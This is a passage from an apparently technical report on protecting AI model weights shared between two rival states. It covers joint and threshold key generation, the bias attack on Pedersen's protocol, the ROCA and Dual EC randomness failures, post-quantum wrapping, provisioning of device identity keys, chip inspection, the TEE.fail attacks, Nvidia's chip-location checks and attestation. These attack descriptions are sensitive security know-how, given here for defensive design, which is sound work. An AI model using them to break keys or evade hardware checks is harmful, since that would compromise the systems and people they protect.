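Even with commitments, P has a small advantage if V reveals first. P then learns the joint key before V does and, if P dislikes it, can pretend that something broke and ask to start again. Katz proves in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that no protocol with a single round of messages can rule out bias, whatever the parties set up beforehand. He seeks protection against both bias and blocking only in groups where most members are honest, because it isn't feasible otherwise, and two rivals don't have an honest majority if one of them cheats.

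This hardly matters for an encryption key, because P can choose only among keys whose private halves it doesn't know. A thousand restarts would let P fix about ten bits of the public key, but that wouldn't help it open the file, and V would surely notice the restarts.

### Splitting a key among several holders

In a simple example of a threshold key, one dealer splits the secret number 7 among three holders so that any two can recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, modulo 11. Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10, holder 2 gets f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and holder 3 gets f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

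Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its value at x = 0. For holders 1 and 2, the calculation is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. For every possible secret, some line passes through both that secret and a given share, so a holder can learn nothing about the secret from one share. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

A dishonest dealer could hand out numbers that don't lie on one line, and different pairs of holders would then recover different secrets. Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check for this. The dealer publishes g raised to each of the line's two numbers, 7 and 3. With g = 2, these are 2^7 = 13 and 2^3 = 8, modulo 23. Holder 1 computes 2^10 = 12 and compares it with 13 × 8 = 104, which is also 12 modulo 23. Holder 2 compares 2^2 = 4 with 13 × 8^2, and holder 3 compares 2^5 = 9 with 13 × 8^3;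 both match. If the dealer had sent holder 1 a 9 instead of a 10, holder 1 would have computed 2^9 = 6 and seen that it didn't match 12.

This dealer still knows the secret. To avoid that, each of the three holders deals shares of its own secret, and each then adds up the shares it receives.

| Dealer and line | Share for holder 1 | Share for holder 2 | Share for holder 3 | g to the power of the secret |
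|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1: 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Holder 2: 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Holder 3: 9 + 6x | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Combined: 9 + 3x | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The shares in the bottom row are sums modulo 11, and they lie on the line 9 + 3x. The joint private key is therefore 9, though nobody has calculated it and no single holder could. The joint public key is the product 13 × 16 × 6, which equals 2^9 modulo 23. Both are 6.

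The holders can use this key without putting it together. To wrap K, the gateway picks a random exponent, say 5. Working modulo 23, it sends out 2^5 = 9 and masks K with the joint public key raised to the same power, 6^5 = 2. Each holder raises 9 to the power of its share, so holder 1 returns 9^1 = 9 and holder 2 returns 9^4 = 6. The centre combines these as 9^2 / 6 = 2 and uses the result to recover K.

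Threshold keys take more organising than joint keys that need every holder. The holders have to exchange shares over private channels, which need keys of their own, and everyone has to see the same published numbers. In ElectionGuard, a voting toolkit that Benaloh and colleagues helped to design, each trustee hashes their own view of the exchange and compares the result with the public record. The instructions for another system, Verificatum, suggest that the operators meet in person with their laptops. Benaloh and colleagues also mention a much simpler method, in which three trustees sit round a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then have all three keys between them.

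### The bias in Pedersen's protocol

A 1991 protocol by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen is built on adding up several dealers' shares, and most later systems follow it. But cryptographers have known since 1999 that a few dishonest participants can bias the key the protocol produces.

The attack exploits the rule for expelling cheats. If a holder complains about a bad share and the dealer can't answer, the group drops that dealer's contribution. Suppose an attacker controls two participants, A and B, and wants the public key to end in a 0 bit. Once everyone has published their numbers, the attacker computes the joint key both with and without A's contribution. If the full key already ends in 0, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise B complains about A, A fails to answer, and the group drops A's contribution. The attacker gets two chances at a 0, so the key ends in 0 about three-quarters of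 the time instead of half.

Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, compare Pedersen's protocol with a repaired version. In the repaired version, dealers first publish blinded commitments, which let holders check their shares but don't reveal g to the power of the secret. The group then settles all complaints and fixes the list of dealers while the joint key is still unknown. After that, the dealers publish the unblinded values. If one of them refuses, the others reconstruct its contribution from the shares they already hold, so dropping out at that point no longer changes the key. The repair requires extra communication and an honest majority. Gennaro and colleagues also found that Pedersen's simpler protocol is good enough for some uses, including a threshold version of Schnorr's signatures.

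In Pedersen's protocol, a dishonest majority can learn the key, which is much more serious than biasing it. Benaloh and colleagues give an example with three trustees, where decryption should require all three keys. Two trustees conspire, and one of them publishes last. It chooses the joint private key it wants, as P did with the number 6, and then works out values that pass every check the honest trustee can make. A published security proof for an election protocol didn't account for this attack. Belenios's designers cite that proof, but their voting system avoids the attack because it also makes each trustee prove that it knows its final share. Benaloh and colleagues prove that, with this addition, a group of trustees smaller than the threshold can't break the encryption as long as the ordinary single-key version is secure.

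In a treaty, P has to allow for every other holder working against it. P therefore can't rely on protocols that assume an honest majority, and proof of possession is essential.

### Weak and planted randomness

All these procedures assume that each party's secret is truly random. A party that buys its key-generating equipment has to trust that the equipment produces random secrets, and two well-known failures show that this trust can be misplaced.

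The first, known as ROCA, became public in 2017. The German chip maker Infineon had supplied a software library that generated RSA keys, a common type of public-key pair, inside smart cards and security chips. To save time, the library built the secret primes from a formula that allowed far too few possibilities. Anyone could recognise an affected public key by its pattern, and the researchers who found the flaw estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or under two months on a thousand. Although independent laboratories had certified the chips, Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. If P and V had both generated their keys on such chips, a thief could have broken both layers in the same way.

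The ROCA flaw appears to have been a mistake, but the weakness in Dual EC was probably deliberate. Dual EC, a random number generator in an American standard from 2006, used two fixed points on an elliptic curve (a mathematical structure used in many public-key systems). In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number relating them, and could use it to predict all later output from a few dozen bytes. In 2013 press reports based on leaked documents indicated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted such a weakness, and the standards body withdrew the generator the next year. The network equipment maker Juniper had used Dual EC in its firewalls. In 2015 it found unauthorised changes in its code, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced one of the points, which suggests that another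 government may be able to take over a back door built for the first.

*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem for login tokens, the small devices that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. The token and the computer generate the key together. In outline, the computer picks a random number v and sends the token a commitment to it. The token picks its own random number w and sends back g^w. The computer then reveals v, and the token uses v + w as its private key. The computer calculates the correct public key itself, as g^w × g^v, and rejects any other. The token can't steer the result because it has to fix w before it sees v, and the computer can't impersonate the token because it never learns w. The system runs on commodity hardware.

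A gateway that decrypts incoming files could generate its key in the same way, with contributions v_P and v_V from the two parties:

Y = g^w × g^(v_P) × g^(v_V)

Even if the chip maker had rigged the gateway's generator so that V's government could predict w, V would still lack v_P and couldn't work out the private key. P and V can each check the formula without trusting the maker.

Getting the first contributions into the gateway is harder. The parties can't safely encrypt them under a gateway key that might not be random, so their representatives would probably have to enter them on site when the gateway is installed. Joint generation also doesn't prevent the gateway from leaking its key later.

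Several keys add little protection if one supplier provides all the equipment. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, in which the trustees were ordinary citizens running pre-installed software on devices they had been given. The election administrator kept the devices and backup copies of the keys in safes. The cryptography required several trustees, but little would have stopped the administrator from acting alone. Swiss Post does somewhat better by running its four key-holding machines on four different operating systems, although it controls all four machines. P and V would have good reason to go further and each build or buy their own equipment.

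### What the encryption costs

Encrypting the checkpoint itself takes little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data with the standard cipher AES and also detects changes to it. They count about 50 operations per byte for the encryption and half as many again for the check, or 75 in total. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, and its fastest links to other chips, called NVLink, carry 900 gigabytes per second. Encrypting all of that traffic would therefore take

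(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11%. For PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server, Petrie and Aarne give 0.5%. Their printed formula repeats the memory speed by mistake, but the result is right for the 128 gigabytes per second that they quote for PCIe elsewhere.

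These are order-of-magnitude figures. Most of an H100's arithmetic capacity is in matrix-multiplication circuits, which aren't suited to AES, so the percentages better indicate how much extra circuitry and energy encryption would need. Petrie and Aarne would prefer a dedicated encryption engine, which can also leak less information through timing and power use. Such engines are already common in network cards.

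By the same count, encrypting the one-terabyte checkpoint takes 75 trillion operations, or about 0.04 seconds of an H100's peak capacity. Encrypting the data in two layers would take 0.08 seconds. The network is a much tighter limit, since the file takes 80 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. To keep up with that connection, an encryption engine has to process 12.5 gigabytes per second, which takes the equivalent of less than 0.05% of one H100's peak capacity.

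AES-GCM requires a different nonce, a value used only once, for each message encrypted under the same key. Petrie and Aarne warn that repeating a nonce even once could let an attacker infer secret key material. The standard also limits a single message to about 69 gigabytes, so the gateway has to split the checkpoint into at least 15 pieces, each with its own nonce. If the gateway lost count after a power failure and started again from the first nonce, it would reuse nonces under the same key. Using a new K after every restart would prevent this.

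### Post-quantum wrapping and the discoveries of 2026

A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and would break the most widely used public-key methods. It would weaken AES with a 256-bit key much less, because the best general quantum search would still need around 2^128 steps. The wrapping around K is therefore the weak point. Someone can copy the encrypted checkpoint today and store it until such a machine exists.

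The two layers may have to last for different lengths of time. P's layer has to keep V out for as long as the weights are worth stealing, which may be only a few years if models keep improving quickly. If the model passes its tests, V soon hands over its key and no longer needs its layer. But if the model fails because it is dangerous, V never releases its key, and its layer has to keep P out indefinitely.

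Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The main American standard for wrapping keys is ML-KEM, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. At its highest security level, a wrapped key is 1,568 bytes, so even several layers of wrapping add almost nothing to a terabyte of data. Harack and colleagues also expect the switch to post-quantum methods to add little overhead relative to the scale of AI systems.

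In late 2026 AI systems produced new results on both the old and the new algorithms. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, which contain results found by an internal version of its model Claude. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and the related signature standard ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice methods. A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even at the lowest security level, so trying every possible 256-bit session key would be much quicker. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against lattices with less structure, but it expects researchers to make the quantum attack more efficient.

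The other findings concern older cryptography, and much less about them is public. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of American national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster and make their algorithms easy to replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods and will switch their own systems by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

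*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) points out that neither company has named the affected algorithms or said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. It also reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys, a kind of elliptic-curve key, used by certificate authorities from March 2027. That may be a hint, but it doesn't establish which mathematics is at fault. If the weakness is in elliptic curves or discrete logarithms, it could affect the joint keys, Schnorr proofs and True2F-style generation described above.

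A gateway designed now should therefore not depend on a single algorithm. Martin reports that the review panel advised organisations to choose the strongest settings their equipment can handle and to combine methods that rest on unrelated mathematical problems. Chrome and Mozilla already recommend such a hybrid for websites. It combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. With double encryption, each layer has to be a hybrid. Only V's layer protects V against P, so if P used one method and V the other, a break in V's algorithm would let P open the file, however strong P's own layer was.

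Layered keys adapt to this easily, because the gateway can nest any wrapping methods. Threshold keys are harder to adapt, because the simple addition of shares works with discrete logarithms but doesn't carry over directly to ML-KEM. Instead, the gateway, which already has K in memory, can act as the dealer by splitting K into shares and wrapping each one under a different holder's hybrid key. Any t holders can then recover K, but fewer than t shares aren't enough, even with unlimited computing power. But the holders no longer have the published numbers that let them check their shares against one another, so they might not discover that the gateway dealt inconsistent shares until they try to open the file.

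## Establishing whose device it is and who knows its secrets

Even if P and V each produce good keys, they can lose the model by delivering those keys to the wrong machine. V can recognise the gateway remotely only by signatures made with the gateway's device identity key. A later section covers how V requests and reads a signed statement.

V therefore depends on the claims that a certain public key belongs to this gateway and that nobody outside the gateway knows the matching private key. Inspectors can check the first claim by visiting the machine, but no inspection can settle the second, because copying a private key leaves no mark on the original.

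Normally the chip's maker vouches for both. It signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip, and anyone can check the certificate with the maker's public key. A dishonest maker, or one under pressure from its government, could keep a copy of a real chip's private key or certify a key pair that was never inside any chip, and these two abuses require different precautions.

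### How the key gets into the chip

In the oldest method, injection, a machine at the factory generates a secret and writes it into the chip, usually by blowing microscopic fuses. Intel has described doing this for SGX, its early confidential-computing system. A guarded offline facility generates a secret for each processor, and Intel keeps a database of these secrets so that it can later recognise each processor remotely and issue it new keys. Each processor also contains another secret that Intel says it does not keep, but outsiders cannot check this.

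If a chip generates its own secret, the secret never has to leave the chip. Apple says a random number generator inside its chips' security processor creates each secret during manufacture, and that software running there writes it to the fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can record it. This leaves fewer people and machines to trust. But a maker that rigged the generator to start from a small seed, as described earlier, could recompute the secret without copying it.

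A third method stores no secret, so someone who scans the chip while it is switched off can't read the key. Instead, a physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives the key from tiny accidental differences in the hardware. One common type uses ordinary memory cells, each of which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Small differences between transistors determine which value a cell takes, and most cells settle the same way every time. The chip corrects the few that vary and hashes the pattern into a key.

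Some physically unclonable functions (PUFs) can be cloned despite their name. Researchers in Berlin made a physical copy of a memory-based PUF in 2013. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the secret passes through wires and registers whenever the chip reads it, where an attacker with laboratory probes might capture it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest applying the same idea to the enclosure around the device. A conductive mesh runs through the walls, and the device derives its key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting through the wall changes these properties and destroys the key, even if the power is off. Deriving the key may take seconds, however, so they would add sensors that can respond within milliseconds. The enclosure also helps two rival states because workers can fit it long after the chip has left the factory, with inspectors from both sides present.

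| Source of the secret | Who might know it | What V can confirm | What V has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected by the maker | The maker, and anyone who has broken into its key facility | The chip holds the private key that matches its certificate | The maker has guarded or deleted its copy |
| Generated on the chip | The maker, if it rigged the generator or the factory software | The same, and that any published design has a sound generator | The chip matches the design |
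| Derived from the silicon | Anyone who read out the pattern at the factory or in a laboratory | The chip holds the matching private key | The factory's test circuits never exposed the pattern |
| Derived from the enclosure | Anyone who measured the mesh | The same, and that nobody interfered while workers sealed the enclosure | The circuit that reads the mesh does not leak the result |

With every method, V can at least make sure it is dealing with one particular machine. When the gateway is installed, V's inspectors can give it a random number, watch it sign that number and record the public key that verifies the signature. From then on, V accepts only statements whose signatures verify with that key. If V instead accepted any chip with a valid certificate, P could use a key stolen from any such chip. Recording the key also protects against a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, but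 not against a copy of the gateway's own private key.

### Secrets added after delivery

One answer to a maker that may have kept a copy is to mix in something the maker never had. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, has this feature. Chip companies can build the Caliptra block into their own processors. According to its specification, each chip leaves the factory with a unique device secret, U, from which it derives a factory identity. After delivery, the owner can program 256 bits of random data, called field entropy, into spare fuses. Leaving out some detail, the chip then derives two identity keys:

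factory key = H(U)

owner's key = H(H(U), E)

Here E is the field entropy. Somebody who recorded U at the factory can recompute the factory key but not the owner's key.

The specification is written for data-centre owners, who have no reason to deceive themselves. In the example, P is the owner. If P alone chooses E, the change protects P from a maker that works with V, but it does not protect V from a maker that works with P, because together they would know both U and E. V therefore needs to add its own secret. In principle, P could program half of the fuses and V the other half, each with 128 random bits, which is too many for the other party to guess even with the maker's help. Neither party should enter its half through equipment that the other supplied.

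The parties also need a way to confirm that the new key belongs to the gateway. In Caliptra, the factory key signs the certificate for the owner's key, so anyone who knows U could sign a false certificate for some other key. Inspectors from both sides would therefore have to record the new public key on site, before the gateway did any work.

A harder problem is that neither party can tell whether the chip used E. A rigged chip could ignore most of it and still produce a new, random-looking key. True2F-style generation is stronger because both parties can calculate the correct public key and reject any other. Caliptra's published design lets anyone check that the circuit is meant to use E, but a company builds that circuit into a chip that outsiders can't easily check.

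Both methods protect against copies made in the factory, but not against later leaks.

### Witnesses and published key tables

Outsiders can also watch the provisioning. Apple has described such a procedure for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it, and inspects the server again when it reaches the data centre. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that depend on the secret in the server's security processor. A customer's device won't send data to a server without this certificate.

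This is good evidence that the certificates went to the servers on the bench, but weaker evidence about the chips in them, which Apple designed and had manufactured before the observer got involved. A state that distrusted Apple would also want to choose the observer.

Petrie and Aarne propose in a footnote that, for treaty hardware, every party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table of device public keys, and that third parties compare the tables. Today the manufacturer normally supplies the table. Nvidia does so for sites that check their devices without an internet connection.

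Suppose V's observers see 4,000 gateways leave the production line, but the maker's table lists 4,001. The extra entry could be for a key pair on P's laptop, with a matching certificate. Comparing the maker's table with V's would expose it, because V's table has no such entry. The comparison would also show if someone had replaced a genuine gateway's public key in the maker's records. The tables aren't large. A million public keys of the largest size in ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. If the parties agree on a format, they only have to compare one hash of each table, and if the hashes differ, they can look for the entries that don't match.

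A disagreement doesn't show who is lying, since V could publish a false entry to discredit a gateway. The parties can usually settle the matter by having the device sign again in front of everyone.

The tables are of little use unless the observers compile them independently. Each team has to bring its own equipment, have every device sign a random number and record the key that verifies the signature. If the teams copy the keys from the maker's screen instead, their tables provide no independent check on the maker's. Matching tables also can't reveal whether the maker kept copies of the private keys, because the public keys would still be genuine. Witnesses and added secrets work best together, because witnesses establish which devices exist and added secrets make the factory's copies of the keys useless.

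### Moving approval away from the maker

Even if the maker has no copy of the identity key, it can usually sign new firmware, the low-level software that the chip loads first. Chips with a feature called secure boot run only firmware that the maker has signed. If the maker can still sign firmware after the gateway is installed, it can write a version that reveals the key.

Updates in Petrie and Aarne's design can change the approval rules, so the maker could use its authority once, to replace its own key with keys belonging to P and V. The section on holding and replacing keys covers how many signatures each change should need. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, already separates a chip's creator from its owner and lets control of the owner's software pass to a new owner.

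One gap in the handover is that the maker could have signed a harmful update in advance and given it to P. Petrie and Aarne note that it is harder to prove that a key never signed something than to prove that it did. To prove that the key never signed a certain update, the parties would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that ever held it. Chips with rollback protection help, because they refuse firmware with a version number below a stored minimum. But a pre-signed update could carry a very high version number, so raising the minimum isn't enough, and the handover must also cancel the maker's key.

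The other gap is in the chip's first instructions, which are part of the silicon, so no later vote can change them. If they accept the maker's key in a repair mode, the maker keeps control of the chip whatever the approval list contains. OpenTitan's creator also continues to sign an early stage of the startup software. To find out whether a maker has kept this kind of control, the parties need the chip's design and some assurance that the chip matches it.

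### What chip inspection can and can't find

Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips. They also say that checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the source code of its design, a basic step in inspection, is still an open problem.

A team from Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy published one of the few full trials of a related task, in which the inspectors had the finished layout files to compare with the chips. One group made 40 small changes to the files for four chips. The other group stripped down the manufactured chips, photographed them with an electron microscope and found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip, from the 28-nanometre generation introduced in about 2011. An H100 is made with a much finer process and contains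 80 billion transistors.

Some changes are also hard to see. In 2013 researchers showed how a factory could weaken the random number generator in an Intel design by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors without altering the visible wiring. The output would still have passed standard tests. Other researchers later showed that suitable microscopy can reveal such changes, but inspectors have to know to look for them.

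For now, fully examining a chip destroys it, as in the Bochum trial, so anyone using a chip has to rely on what inspectors found in others. X-ray methods may eventually leave the chip intact. In 2024 a Swiss-led team used them to reach a resolution of about 4 nanometres, but only on a tiny piece cut from a chip.

Sampling offers little protection when an attacker needs to alter only one device. Checking 300 randomly chosen chips out of 100,000 will find an altered chip about 95% of the time if 1% of them are altered, but only 0.3% of the time if just one is.

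V can improve its odds by choosing which device goes into service. Suppose the maker delivers 100 gateways, and V picks one at random to install and another 30 to take apart. If the maker has altered a single gateway, V installs it only 1% of the time. Altering more of them raises the chance that V installs a bad one, but also the chance that V finds one on the bench. With m altered gateways, the maker's chance of success is m/100 multiplied by the chance that none of the other m − 1 is among the 30. This peaks at three altered gateways:

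(3/100) × (69/99) × (68/98) ≈ 1.5%

The calculation assumes that taking a gateway apart always reveals the change, which the Bochum results don't support for advanced chips. It also covers only changes to individual devices. If the fault is in the shared design, every gateway has it, and choosing gateways at random doesn't help. P also keeps the gateway in its own building after installation, which gives it an opportunity to alter the device later.

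A gateway needs far less computing power than an AI chip, so its security processor could be made with an older production process, whose chips inspectors can photograph reliably. Petrie and Aarne also suggest field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may make them easier to check. Because the same logic can run in many different arrangements, a factory can't easily predict where to put a hidden change.

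### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to the servers and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from the confidential-computing features of current Intel and AMD processors. These included the Intel keys that a server uses to prove its identity to outsiders, so the researchers could sign false statements that passed the standard checks. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the host processor, so an attacker could also convince a customer that a job was running on protected AI chips when it wasn't. Two related attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory.

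Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these features to withstand attacks by someone with physical access. AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia cited physical security at the data centre as an additional safeguard.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since the cloud company has a reputation to lose and guards its buildings. In the treaty case, P owns the building and employs the guards, so nobody should use these products alone to protect V from P. The attacks also show that an identity key can be copied cheaply, which is a danger described in the first section.

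Revoking a stolen identity key helps only after someone discovers the theft, which may go unnoticed because the attacked server keeps working normally. Recording the gateway's public key at installation would protect V from keys stolen from other devices, but not from P opening this gateway and stealing its key.

V therefore needs a key-erasing enclosure around the whole gateway. Such enclosures exist for small devices, and when Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, all from IBM or Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. They still think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A high cost per device may be enough protection for a rule that covers thousands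 of AI chips, but P would have to pay it only once to defeat a single gateway guarding a model worth billions of dollars.

### Nvidia's keys as the root of trust

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, out of the millions that Nvidia has sold. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free managed service, with an open-source version, that also monitors the chips' health and checks their integrity cryptographically.

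The announcement came during a political crisis over smuggling. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Congress may soon make checks of this kind compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that audits at regular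 intervals give a cheat time to move the evidence. On 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor of the bill, who says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

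The most demanding option in the bill is for the chip to answer signals, or pings, from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its question, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the key that signed the reply was within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This locates the chip only if no other device has its identity key. If a smuggler had copied the key, a computer in an approved data centre could answer promptly while the chip was in another country.

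This arrangement is useful to the American government even though Nvidia controls both the keys and the service. Nvidia is an American company, so the government can demand its records, question its staff under oath and punish it for false reports. The government therefore doesn't need a mathematical guarantee that Nvidia kept no copies of the keys. The main gap is that smugglers don't enrol their chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but have significant shortcomings. It also identifies a conflict of interest over who runs the system, and recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers.

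A rival state would gain very little from any of this. Suppose P is the United States and V is China. V would have to accept certificates from a company under P's laws, and results from servers run by that company or a contractor P approved. V could read the open-source code and see what the software reports, but it couldn't tell whether the chip that signed the report was genuine, or whether an American government office had a copy of its key. CSET's third party would address Nvidia's commercial interests but not this problem, because BIS would do the certifying.

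With the roles reversed, a Chinese P would have other fears, such as the maker helping V to impersonate the gateway so that P sent its secrets to an American machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes how location checks could support "geolocking", which disables chips in forbidden places. When Nvidia launched its location service in December 2025, it said that the service had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Such assurances had already failed to satisfy China's internet regulator, which summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. An outsider can't confirm that denial from the finished chip, for the same reason that V can't confirm that nobody has copied a key.

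O'Gara and colleagues note that the companies that dominate AI chip production are mostly in countries allied with the United States, so China can't easily obtain equivalent chips from a maker it trusts more. But the gateway could come from elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could jointly vet separate monitoring devices and attach them to existing AI chips. Both sides could attend the installation of such a gateway and contribute secrets to establish its identity, and it would need no certificate from Nvidia. It would still depend on Nvidia's chips to send the weights unencrypted.

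## Checking which keys the device has loaded

Once V's inspectors have recorded the gateway's identity key, V can check the gateway from abroad by requesting an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code and settings it is running. P needs this attestation as much as V does, since V may have helped to supply the equipment.

Commercial processors sign a hash of the program they started and a few bytes that the program supplies, but they can't directly attest to P's key or V's key. The procedure below therefore uses those bytes for the key list. All its parts are in commercial use, but nobody appears to have combined them in a gateway with keys from two rivals.

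### The procedure

1. Both sides review the source code of the gateway's program. Each compiles it on its own machines, and they compare hashes of the results.
2. The gateway starts the program, and the hardware hashes the code as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. P and V each send the gateway a public key and a fresh nonce, in this case a long random number that the sender has never used before.
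4. The gateway signs one statement covering the measurement, the complete list of keys and both nonces.
5. Each side checks the statement with its own software. Encryption starts only when both have approved.

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because the compiler may record details such as the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source always gives the same file and the same hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that without reproducible builds, an outsider can tell that a machine is running some fixed program but not which one. They add that a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

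The reviewers also have to look for ways to change the program later. Trask and colleagues give the example of an administrator who logs in remotely after the machine has signed the program's hash and alters the code. The gateway's program should therefore have no remote login, and no way to load more code or accept another key after the list is complete. It should also erase each session key after use.

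Reviewers cannot rebuild all of the software, because processor makers keep the source code of their lowest-level firmware secret. Trask and colleagues accept this, partly because the firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use it to single out a victim. That would reassure a state less, because a government that knew of a flaw in every chip could save it for use against this gateway alone.

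Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's server processors take the measurement. The processor loads the program in blocks called pages, and updates a running hash after each one:

new hash = H(old hash, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final value. But the measurement leaves out anything the program loads after startup, including the parties' public keys. P and V could build their keys into the program instead, but then every key change would require a new build and a restart.

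AMD's signed report has 64 bytes for the program's own data. An ML-KEM public key is much longer, so the gateway has to write the key list in a separate document and put that document's hash in the report. Asad and colleagues describe this as the standard method for long documents.

The processor signs the 64 bytes without checking them, so a program could supply the hash of a false list. V can trust the list only because the same report contains the measurement of the program that supplied the hash, and V's reviewers have read that program and found that it always reports the keys it uses.

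### The signed statement, field by field

For P's checkpoint, the statement could look like this. The values are invented, and each hash or random number is cut to four characters.

| Field | Value | What the parties compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's identity | 5e07 | The public key that inspectors recorded at installation |
| Firmware version | 12 | The lowest version both sides accept |
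| Debugging | Off | The agreed setting |
| Program measurement | 7c1e | The value each side calculated from its own build |
| Run key | a93b | Nothing, but both sides use it to send the gateway secrets |
| Number of data keys | 2 | The agreed number |
| Key 1, inner layer | 3fa2 | P's public key |
| Key 2, outer layer | b90d | V's public key |
| P's nonce | 61d8 | The number P has just sent |
| V's nonce | e24c | The number V has just sent |
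| Signature | Covers every field above | The gateway's public identity key |

In AMD's format, the first four fields would be in the report itself and the next six in the hashed document. The run key is the public half of a key pair that the gateway generates each time it starts.

The next table shows how the parties would catch five kinds of cheating.

| What has happened | What the statement contains | Which check fails |
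|---|---|---|
| V has put a key of its own in P's place | Key 1 is c417 | P's comparison of key 1 with its own public key |
| Someone has added a third key | The number of keys is 3, with an extra entry | The comparison of the whole list |
| P has replayed an old statement | V's nonce is 0b95 | V's comparison with the number it has just sent |
| Someone has edited the list after signing | The list looks correct | The signature |
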